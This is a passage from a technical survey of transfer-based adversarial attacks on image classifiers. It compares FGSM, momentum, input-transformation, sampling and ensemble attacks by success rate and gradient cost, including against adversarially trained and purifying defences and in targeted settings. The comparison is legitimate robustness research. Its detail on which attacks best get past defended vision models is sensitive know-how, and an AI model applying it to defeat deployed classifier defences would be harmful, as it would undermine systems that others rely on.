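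Scale invariance (SIM), which averages gradients over five copies of the image, reaches 43.5% in the benchmark with 50 gradients, slightly below DIM with ten. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' experiments on Inception v3, SIM did better than DIM, reaching 66.9% against 59.2% on three normally trained victims. More copies can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the surrogate and the victims.

An attacker can also combine resizing with extra sampling. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different families directly, because they can be used together. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' tests, adding DIM to EMI-FGSM raised its average on the same three victims from 67.4% to 77.4%, and on three adversarially trained victims from 17.0% to 22.4%, while the number of gradients stayed at 110. An attacker who already uses DIM would then have to decide whether gaining 18 points on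 normally trained victims and 7 on adversarially trained ones justifies computing 100 more gradients.

In a second comparison, DIM did better than variance tuning. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with ε = 16, ten steps of 2 levels, and 5,000 images that it classified correctly. Averaged over eight undefended victims, MI-FGSM scored 63.7%, NI-FGSM 67.7%, variance tuning 74.5% and DIM 82.9%. DIM beat variance tuning on every victim, including a vision transformer (53.4% against 48.4%).

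Their paper proposes a method, Season, that splits each gradient into coarse and fine detail and keeps a separate running sum for each. It needs one additional gradient per image. Adding Season to variance tuning brought the average to 82.8%, but plain DIM reached about the same average with a small fraction of the gradients.

The two studies' results also differ on other points. SIM lowered the momentum attack's average by 5 points in Wang, Gao and Xu's tests but raised it by 10 in the benchmark. MI-FGSM fooled a ViT victim 29.3% of the time in their tests, twice as often as in the benchmark. Different pretrained weights might explain some of this. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights, which they note were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the older ones. The studies also filter their images differently and may implement the transformations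 differently.

DIM's advantage over MI-FGSM is more consistent. Wang, Gao and Xu repeated this comparison with α = ε/T on 1,024 images, using five convolutional surrogates and budgets of ε = 8 and 16. DIM led in all ten cases, by 10.7 to 16.9 points. With ResNet-50 at ε = 16, it led by 13.8 points, close to the benchmark's 12.4 but less than the 19.2 in their main experiment.

### Different results from about 200 gradients

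VMI-FGSM, GRA and MEF use almost the same number of gradients, yet they average 48.8%, 65.4% and 75.7% in the benchmark. Where and how an attack samples its gradients therefore matters a great deal. GRA's 16.6-point lead over VMI-FGSM independently supports the similar lead reported in GRA's own paper.

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, introduced the attack that the benchmark lists as MEF. They wanted the finished image to lie in a broad region of high loss, not on a narrow peak. Their objective is the average loss at N sampled points, minus a penalty for the spread of those losses:

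$$L = E(J) - \lambda\,\sigma(J)$$

Here E(J) is the average loss, σ(J) its standard deviation, and λ the weight of the penalty. At each step, the attack draws 20 random points within 32 levels of the current image and shifts each by up to 2.4 levels before computing its gradient. The shift is meant to reach the nearby point where the loss is lowest. Finding that point would normally take more gradients, but the attack estimates the direction from gradients saved at the previous two steps. Ten steps therefore need 200 gradients.

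Qiu and colleagues reported that their method, MEF, beat the best existing attack with half the computation. MEF also ranks higher in the benchmark, where PGN, a related attack that penalises steep gradients, averages 68.2% over the 12 victims, 7.5 points below MEF. PGN compares gradients at pairs of points, so with 20 samples per step it needs about 400 gradients, twice as many as MEF.

The explanation for MEF's success is less certain than its results. Qiu and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty on uneven losses, to α/T. With their step size of 1.6/255, this is about 0.0006, so the penalty can hardly affect the direction of the attack. At the second step, the shift moves the sampled points towards higher loss, the opposite of the stated aim, because the older of the two saved gradients is still zero. They chose this formula for the shift over a simpler one because the resulting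 attacks transferred better in their tests. The extra shift may help by making the sampled gradients more varied, much as resizing does, but testing this would require comparing it with random shifts of the same size.

### The dispute over baselines

Wang, Ge and colleagues complain that many papers claim progress by omitting strong competitors. They point out that several gradient-based attacks proposed after VMI-FGSM fail to beat it. They also find that some attacks that average over several transformed copies of an image do no better than DEM, an early extension of DIM that averages over several resized copies. Some papers also compare a new transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which is an easy test because transformation-based attacks often do better.

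The complaint has merit, but VMI-FGSM is an unsuitable yardstick for many of these attacks because it uses 210 gradients per image. Apart from VMI-FGSM and the four basic variants (FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM), the benchmark contains 22 gradient-based attacks, and 11 of them score lower on average than VMI-FGSM. At least seven of those 11 appear, from their published updates, to need no more than 20 gradients per image, so their lower averages are not evidence that they are poor methods.

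Wang, Ge and colleagues name two examples, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM. Zou and colleagues first published AI-FGTM, the tanh-and-Adam attack, in 2020, a year before VMI-FGSM, so they could not have used VMI-FGSM as a baseline. AI-FGTM averages 31.0% over the 12 victims, which is below MI-FGSM at the same ten gradients. Scoring below MI-FGSM is a fairer criticism, although Zou and colleagues mainly wanted a less visible perturbation. AdaMSI-FGM adjusts both the momentum and the step size as it runs. It averages 34.9%, about the same as NI-FGSM, and both use one gradient per step.

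A patch-wise attack shows most clearly why a comparison should include the number of gradients each attack needs. When a pixel's accumulated change would exceed ε, it passes the excess to the surrounding pixels. (The benchmark calls it PI-FGSM, but it is unrelated to the attack of that name by Wang, Lin and colleagues.) It needs ten gradients and averages 40.2% across all victims, well below VMI-FGSM. On the five defended victims, however, it averages 42.2%, slightly more than VMI-FGSM, which needs 210 gradients.

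Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that future papers report computational overhead, since many recent attacks gain transferability by computing more gradients, but they don't report it for their own results. The omission matters most for attacks with nested loops, such as RAP, which searches for the worst nearby point before taking a step. Qiu and colleagues run RAP for 400 steps, with ten inner steps before each one after the first 100, for a total of about 3,400 gradients per image. RAP averages 49.8% in the benchmark, slightly less than EMI-FGSM. Whether that is reasonable or very poor for the computation involved depends on how many steps the benchmark actually used.

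Fair testing also requires images that an attacker could submit. Some studies evaluate adversarial examples as floating-point arrays, with pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before giving it to the victim model.

### Equal computation instead of equal steps

Wu and colleagues partly equalised the computation in their 100-gradient test, and Li and colleagues did so by allowing only one altered copy per step. Qiu and colleagues use 20 samples per step for every sampling attack, which raises EMI-FGSM from its usual 110 gradients to 200 and puts it almost level with VMI-FGSM and MEF. Their MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM baselines use only ten gradients. These studies don't show how well a tuned momentum attack would do with 200 gradients, with or without random resizing.

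Suya and colleagues compared attacks at equal running time instead and found that some reached higher success rates when they could use the time for more iterations. A ten-step comparison therefore particularly disadvantages MI-FGSM if more steps, with a suitable step size, would raise its success rate.

By their criterion, the most successes in a given time, FGSM can beat MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM when the attacker has plenty of images to choose from. On the HGD defence, the benchmark gives success rates of 8.8% for FGSM, 17.9% for MI-FGSM and 47.5% for VMI-FGSM. I-FGSM scores 5.9%, so HGD probably misclassifies no more than about 5.9% of the images without an attack. If so, FGSM causes errors on at least 2.9% of them. With 210 gradients, an attacker could perturb 210 images with FGSM and cause about six errors. The same computation would yield at most four successes from 21 images with MI-FGSM,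 and on average half a success from one image with VMI-FGSM.

FGSM therefore produces the most successes per gradient even on a victim that it rarely fools. This helps an attacker who needs only a few images out of thousands to get through, no matter which. An attacker who must alter one particular photograph cannot make up for a low success rate by attacking others, so it is probably worth computing 210 gradients to raise the chance of success from 8.8% to 47.5%. MEF raises it to 86.7% with about as many gradients.

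## When the ranking changes: several surrogates, defended victims and targeted attacks

FGSM's advantage over plain iteration disappears when the attacker uses several surrogates at once to build each image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* explains that an image that fools all the surrogates is more likely to fool other models too. Wang, Ge and colleagues credit a team led by Liu with the first such attack, which averaged the surrogates' predicted probabilities.

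### Three ways to combine surrogates

Dong and colleagues compared three ways to merge K surrogates into one loss. Write l_k for surrogate k's logits, p_k for its probability for the true class y, J_k for its loss and w_k for its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The combined losses are

$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big)_y, \qquad J_{\text{predictions}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k, \qquad J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k\, J_k$$

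FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM then use the gradient of the combined loss exactly as they would use the gradient of a single surrogate.

The three losses give the surrogates different amounts of influence. Suppose there are only two classes, and three equally weighted surrogates give the true class probabilities of 99%, 50% and 1%. If a change to the image would shift each surrogate's logits by the same amount, their shares of the combined gradient are as follows:

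| Probability of the true class | Logits | Predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 93% | 33% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% | 66% |

Averaging the losses gives most of the weight to a surrogate that the image already fools, and averaging the predictions gives most of it to the undecided one. Only averaging the logits weights all three equally, including the surrogate that still classifies the image correctly. Dong and colleagues prefer logits for a different reason, arguing that logits preserve more of the detail in each model's output.

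"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" compares attacks that average the surrogate models' logits, predictions or losses. Averaging logits gave the best transfer in all 12 comparisons. With MI-FGSM, the average success rate on an unseen model was 78.8% for logits, 75.4% for predictions and 72.6% for losses.

An attack with T steps on K surrogates computes K times T gradients, one per surrogate at each step. An attacker who averages losses can process the surrogates one after another and add up their gradients. The other two methods need every surrogate's output before any backward pass can start, so they use more memory or repeat some computation.

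### Plain iteration overtakes the single step

Dong and colleagues took four normally trained networks, built images on three of them and tested the images on the fourth. They used the usual ε = 16, T = 10 and μ = 1. These are the success rates on the fourth network when they averaged logits:

| Network left out | FGSM (3 gradients) | I-FGSM (30 gradients) | MI-FGSM (30 gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
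| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Average | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Average with one surrogate | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |

I-FGSM now beats FGSM on every victim. Two additional surrogates raise its average by about 34 points, compared with about 12 for FGSM. Momentum still adds 21 points to I-FGSM's average.

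This result is good evidence for the overfitting explanation. If later steps exploit peculiarities of one network, they should harm transfer less when the attack must fool all three networks, because a peculiarity of one contributes little to the combined loss. The result also fits Dong and colleagues' analogy with training, in which extra surrogates act like extra training data.

The alternative explanation is that I-FGSM's steps cancel out and leave too small a perturbation. This can explain the reversal only if combining surrogates also makes the gradient signs steadier. Dong and colleagues do not report the size of these perturbations, but in the targeted experiment by Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, I-FGSM changed pixels by only a fifth of the budget on average, even with three surrogates. Cancellation therefore probably persists, which would also explain why momentum still helps so much.

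I-FGSM's lead over FGSM ranges from 26 points on Inception v3 to less than 8 on ResNet-152. When ResNet-152 is the victim, all three surrogates belong to the Inception family, so I-FGSM's extra steps may still fit the image to features that Inception networks share. Three similar surrogates would then protect less against overfitting than three more varied ones.

### Surrogates compared with samples

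An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it for more surrogates or for more gradients from one surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark includes an ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, with MI-FGSM as the default attack. The averages below cover the nine victims outside that ensemble, four vision transformers and five defended models. The gradient counts for VMI-FGSM and MEF again assume the settings in their original papers.

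| Attack | Surrogates | Gradients per image | Average over nine victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing (DIM) | 1 | 10 | 39.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 1 | 210 | 43.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 4 | 40 | 52.2% |
| MEF | 1 | 200 | 69.7% |

Adding three surrogates nearly doubles MI-FGSM's average and puts it 9 points ahead of VMI-FGSM with less than a fifth as many gradients. Gradient counts measure computation only approximately here, because a pass through VGG-16 takes much more arithmetic than one through ResNet-50, and a pass through MobileNet-v2 takes much less. Well-chosen samples from a single network can still do better than a plain ensemble, as they do in MEF, but MEF needs five times as many gradients.

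The results of Wang, Ge and colleagues hardly support their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that four more elaborate methods outperform a plain ensemble. On the same nine victims, AdaEA, which adapts each surrogate's weight, averages 52.6%, 0.4 points above the plain ensemble. The other three, SVRE, SMER and CWA, fall below the plain ensemble, averaging 51.4%, 51.7% and 43.2%. Tao and colleagues also found that MI-FGSM with equally weighted logits beat both SVRE and AdaEA on Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2. An attacker who can run several surrogates has little reason to tune their weights before adding momentum.

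### Adversarially trained victims

FGSM also transfers better than I-FGSM from a single surrogate to adversarially trained networks, but the order again reverses with several surrogates. Dong and colleagues combined the logits of six networks and tested the resulting adversarial images on a seventh, trained with ensemble adversarial training. The iterative attacks took 20 steps, so they needed 120 gradients per image, while FGSM needed six.

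| Network left out | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adversarially trained Inception v3 | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Second adversarially trained Inception v3 | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

I-FGSM leads on all three victims, but only by 3 to 4 points, which is small for an attack that uses 20 times as many gradients. MI-FGSM succeeds about twice as often as I-FGSM. Its average on these victims is 33.7%, compared with 17.0% with one surrogate and ten steps.

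The six surrogates included the other two adversarially trained networks, so the attacker knew what kind of defence to expect and had examples of it. This probably matters, because in the 2026 benchmark, adding three ordinary convolutional networks to ResNet-50 raises MI-FGSM's success against the adversarially trained victim only from 40.6% to 43.4%. The same addition helps more against the purifying defences, raising success from 17.9% to 63.0% on HGD, from 58.5% to 93.8% on NRP and from 13.3% to 20.6% on DiffPure.

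Changing the surrogate can help more than adding others. The benchmark includes DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images. Images built on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 fool the adversarially trained victim 70.8% of the time and average an 85.8% success rate over all 12 victims. The benchmark's default for such methods is ten MI-FGSM steps. If DRA follows it, each image takes only ten gradient computations, but the attacker must first fine-tune the surrogate. The fine-tuning is done once, so it adds less computation per image as the number of images grows.

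Dong and colleagues' winning entry in the untargeted contest at NIPS 2017 also mixed ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. It took ten MI-FGSM steps on eight networks, which required 80 gradients per image. Seven of the networks had equal weights. The eighth, an Inception v3 with an older form of adversarial training, had a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

### A limit on Euclidean length

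Replacing the limit on each pixel with one on the perturbation's Euclidean length, or L2 norm, changes the order again. The one-step attack moves the image along the gradient itself instead of its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon_2\, \frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2}$$

The iterative version takes T such steps of length ε₂/T, and the momentum version follows the running sum of gradients. Dong and colleagues set ε₂ to the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 16, as in their single-surrogate test. Some pixels can therefore change by much more than 16 if others change by less.

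With six surrogates and 20 steps, they measured these rates on the network left out:

| Network left out | One step | Iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 52.7% | 65.3% | 89.7% |
| Inception v4 | 49.3% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.4% | 54.3% | 86.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.6% | 44.7% | 81.4% |
| First adversarially trained Inception v3 | 35.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Second adversarially trained Inception v3 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 66.5% |
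| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 32.4% | 19.9% | 56.4% |

The one-step method beats plain iteration on all three adversarially trained networks and, narrowly, on ResNet-152. The 1.1-point difference on the second adversarially trained Inception v3 could be chance, but the 12.5-point difference on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 is too large to be chance.

Using several surrogates narrows the gap between the one-step attack and the plain iterative attack, but does not guarantee that the iterative attack will do better. With one surrogate and ten steps, the one-step attack averaged 33.3% on the adversarially trained networks and the iterative attack 21.9%. With six surrogates and 20 steps, the averages were 35.1% and 28.6%.

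Perturbation size offers a likely reason for the remaining gap, because the iterative attack's steps partly cancel under this limit too. If every pair of steps has a cosine similarity of c, the final length is

$$\epsilon_2 \sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)\,c}{T}}$$

With 20 steps, this comes to 38% of the limit for c = 0.1 and 72% for c = 0.5. Adversarial training makes a victim more robust to small perturbations, so lost length may reduce the attack's success more there than on an ordinary network. Momentum's steadier steps should lose less length, which is consistent with its large lead.

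All three attacks do better against adversarially trained victims here than under the per-pixel limit. For one-step attacks from a single surrogate, the average rises from 10.6% to 33.3%, even though the two perturbations have about the same Euclidean length. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* notes that adversarial training tends to overfit to the kind of limit used to generate its examples. These victims were trained under a per-pixel limit, so uneven changes could exploit a weakness that their training did not cover.

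### Reaching a chosen class

For a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen class y*, the MI-FGSM update becomes

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dong and colleagues print J(x_t, y*) in the numerator, but they must mean its gradient. The loss is a single positive number, so adding it to every entry of the running sum would darken every pixel, regardless of the image.

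A targeted image must make one class score higher than the other 999, and the first gradient is poorly suited to this. In the gradient of J(x, y*) with respect to the logits, the target's entry is close to −1 and every other class's entry is its current probability. Suppose the surrogate gives an image of a dog a probability of 95% for the correct breed and almost zero for the target, an aeroplane. A step based on this gradient raises the aeroplane's logit and lowers the correct breed's, but does little to lower the logit of a similar breed with a probability of 0.1%. If the step is large, that similar breed may end up with the highest probability. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so if the similar breed's probability rises, the next step starts to push it down.

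Dong and colleagues tested targeted attacks with six surrogates, 20 steps and ε = 48, three times the usual budget, because they considered transfer from one surrogate impossible. FGSM reached the target on its own surrogates at most 0.5% of the time. The iterative attacks did so more than 99% of the time. On the networks left out, the averages were:

| Victims and limit | One step | Iterative | Momentum |
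|---|---|---|---|
| Four normally trained, per pixel | 0.4% | 6.7% | 15.2% |
| Three adversarially trained, per pixel | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Four normally trained, Euclidean length | 0.5% | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| Three adversarially trained, Euclidean length | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

A random wrong label would match the target about 0.1% of the time, so FGSM is practically useless for targeted attacks. Iteration is necessary, and momentum again improves it. Neither has much success against the adversarially trained networks, even with a perturbation that most people would notice.

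Dong and colleagues' targeted contest entry took fewer steps when it used more surrogates. It took 40 steps on two networks (80 gradients) for budgets below 8, and 20 steps on five networks (100 gradients) for larger budgets.

Wang, Ge and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. They do not explain why they chose 300, but they describe the Logit attack as raising the target's logit directly over the same number of steps. Dong and colleagues needed only 20 steps to fool their surrogates nearly every time, so the additional steps are presumably meant to improve transfer. At 1.6 levels per step, 300 steps would also let a pixel cross its whole permitted range 15 times, which leaves ample room for reversals.

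The benchmark's targeted results do not include FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM with one surrogate, so they cannot confirm Dong and colleagues' ranking. At ε = 16, a plain ensemble reached the target at least 98.9% of the time on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 and 40.4% of the time on VGG-16, the four surrogates of the untargeted tests. Its success rate never exceeded 0.9% on any of the other nine victims. Dong and colleagues reported higher rates, but they used a budget three times as large and victims mostly from the same Inception family as the surrogates.

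High success on the surrogate also predicts targeted transfer poorly. The Logit attack succeeded on ResNet-50 57.2% of the time and averaged 11.2% on the other 12 models. Po+Trip, which uses a different measure of distance from the target, succeeded on ResNet-50 every time but averaged 4.3% on the others. A logit has no upper limit, so the Logit attack can keep strengthening the target class after cross-entropy is near its minimum of zero.

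Changing the image before computing each gradient helps more. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine as the attack proceeds, averaged 53.0% over the 12 victims. The Everywhere attack, which was designed for targeted use and tries to place the target in many regions of the image, averaged 36.4%. Wang, Ge and colleagues call Everywhere the strongest method and say that purpose-built attacks generally do better, yet L2T scored higher despite being designed for untargeted attacks. L2T and Everywhere each reached the target on the adversarially trained victim only 0.2% of the time, while OPS, which averages gradients over many combinations of transformations and random perturbations, reached it 45.2% of the time. With 300 steps, an attack that computes one gradient per step needs 300 gradients per image, and attacks that average over several copies need a multiple of that.

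### Vision transformers as surrogates

Most evidence on the basic variants comes from convolutional surrogates. Tao and colleagues' untargeted tests also include ViT-B/16. For each surrogate, the table gives averages over the six other networks.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29.1% | 52.1% | 63.2% | 69.8% |
| VGG-16 | 29.1% | 47.5% | 61.1% | 58.9% |
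| ResNet-50 | 20.4% | 35.2% | 54.1% | Not reported |

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the methods from I-FGSM to EMI-FGSM rank in the same order on every victim. Momentum still beats plain iteration, and the 23-point margin is larger than with either convolutional surrogate. Tao and colleagues did not test FGSM, so it is still unknown whether one step still beats plain iteration when the surrogate is a transformer.

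The choice between the two sampling attacks depends on the surrogate. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, EMI-FGSM beats VMI-FGSM by 4.7 to 8.5 points on all six victims and uses about half as many gradients. With VGG-16, VMI-FGSM is slightly ahead on average.

MI-FGSM images built on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 41.2% of the time, but those built on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 12.5% of the time. Wang, Gao and Xu offer a possible reason for this difference. They found that the ratio of energy in fine detail to energy in coarse structure was 1.75 for ResNet-50's gradient and 0.88 for ViT-B/16's. A perturbation built on ResNet-50 may therefore contain much fine texture that has little effect on a transformer. Their method, Season, handles fine detail and coarse structure separately, and it raised MI-FGSM's success on ViT-B/16 from 29.3% to 34.8%. This gain is modest, so fine texture is unlikely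 to be the whole explanation, and ViT-B/16 may also be harder to fool.

Methods made for transformers can greatly reduce the number of gradients needed. Token gradient regularisation (TGR) limits extreme gradient values as they pass backwards through the transformer's layers, which requires no additional passes. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, TGR images built on a ViT have an average success rate of 67.7% over the same six victims. This is close to the 69.8% for EMI-FGSM in Tao and colleagues' tests, but TGR uses about ten gradients and EMI-FGSM uses 110. The figures come from different studies, but the two studies' success rates for MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate agree to within about 2 percentage points on each of the six victims.
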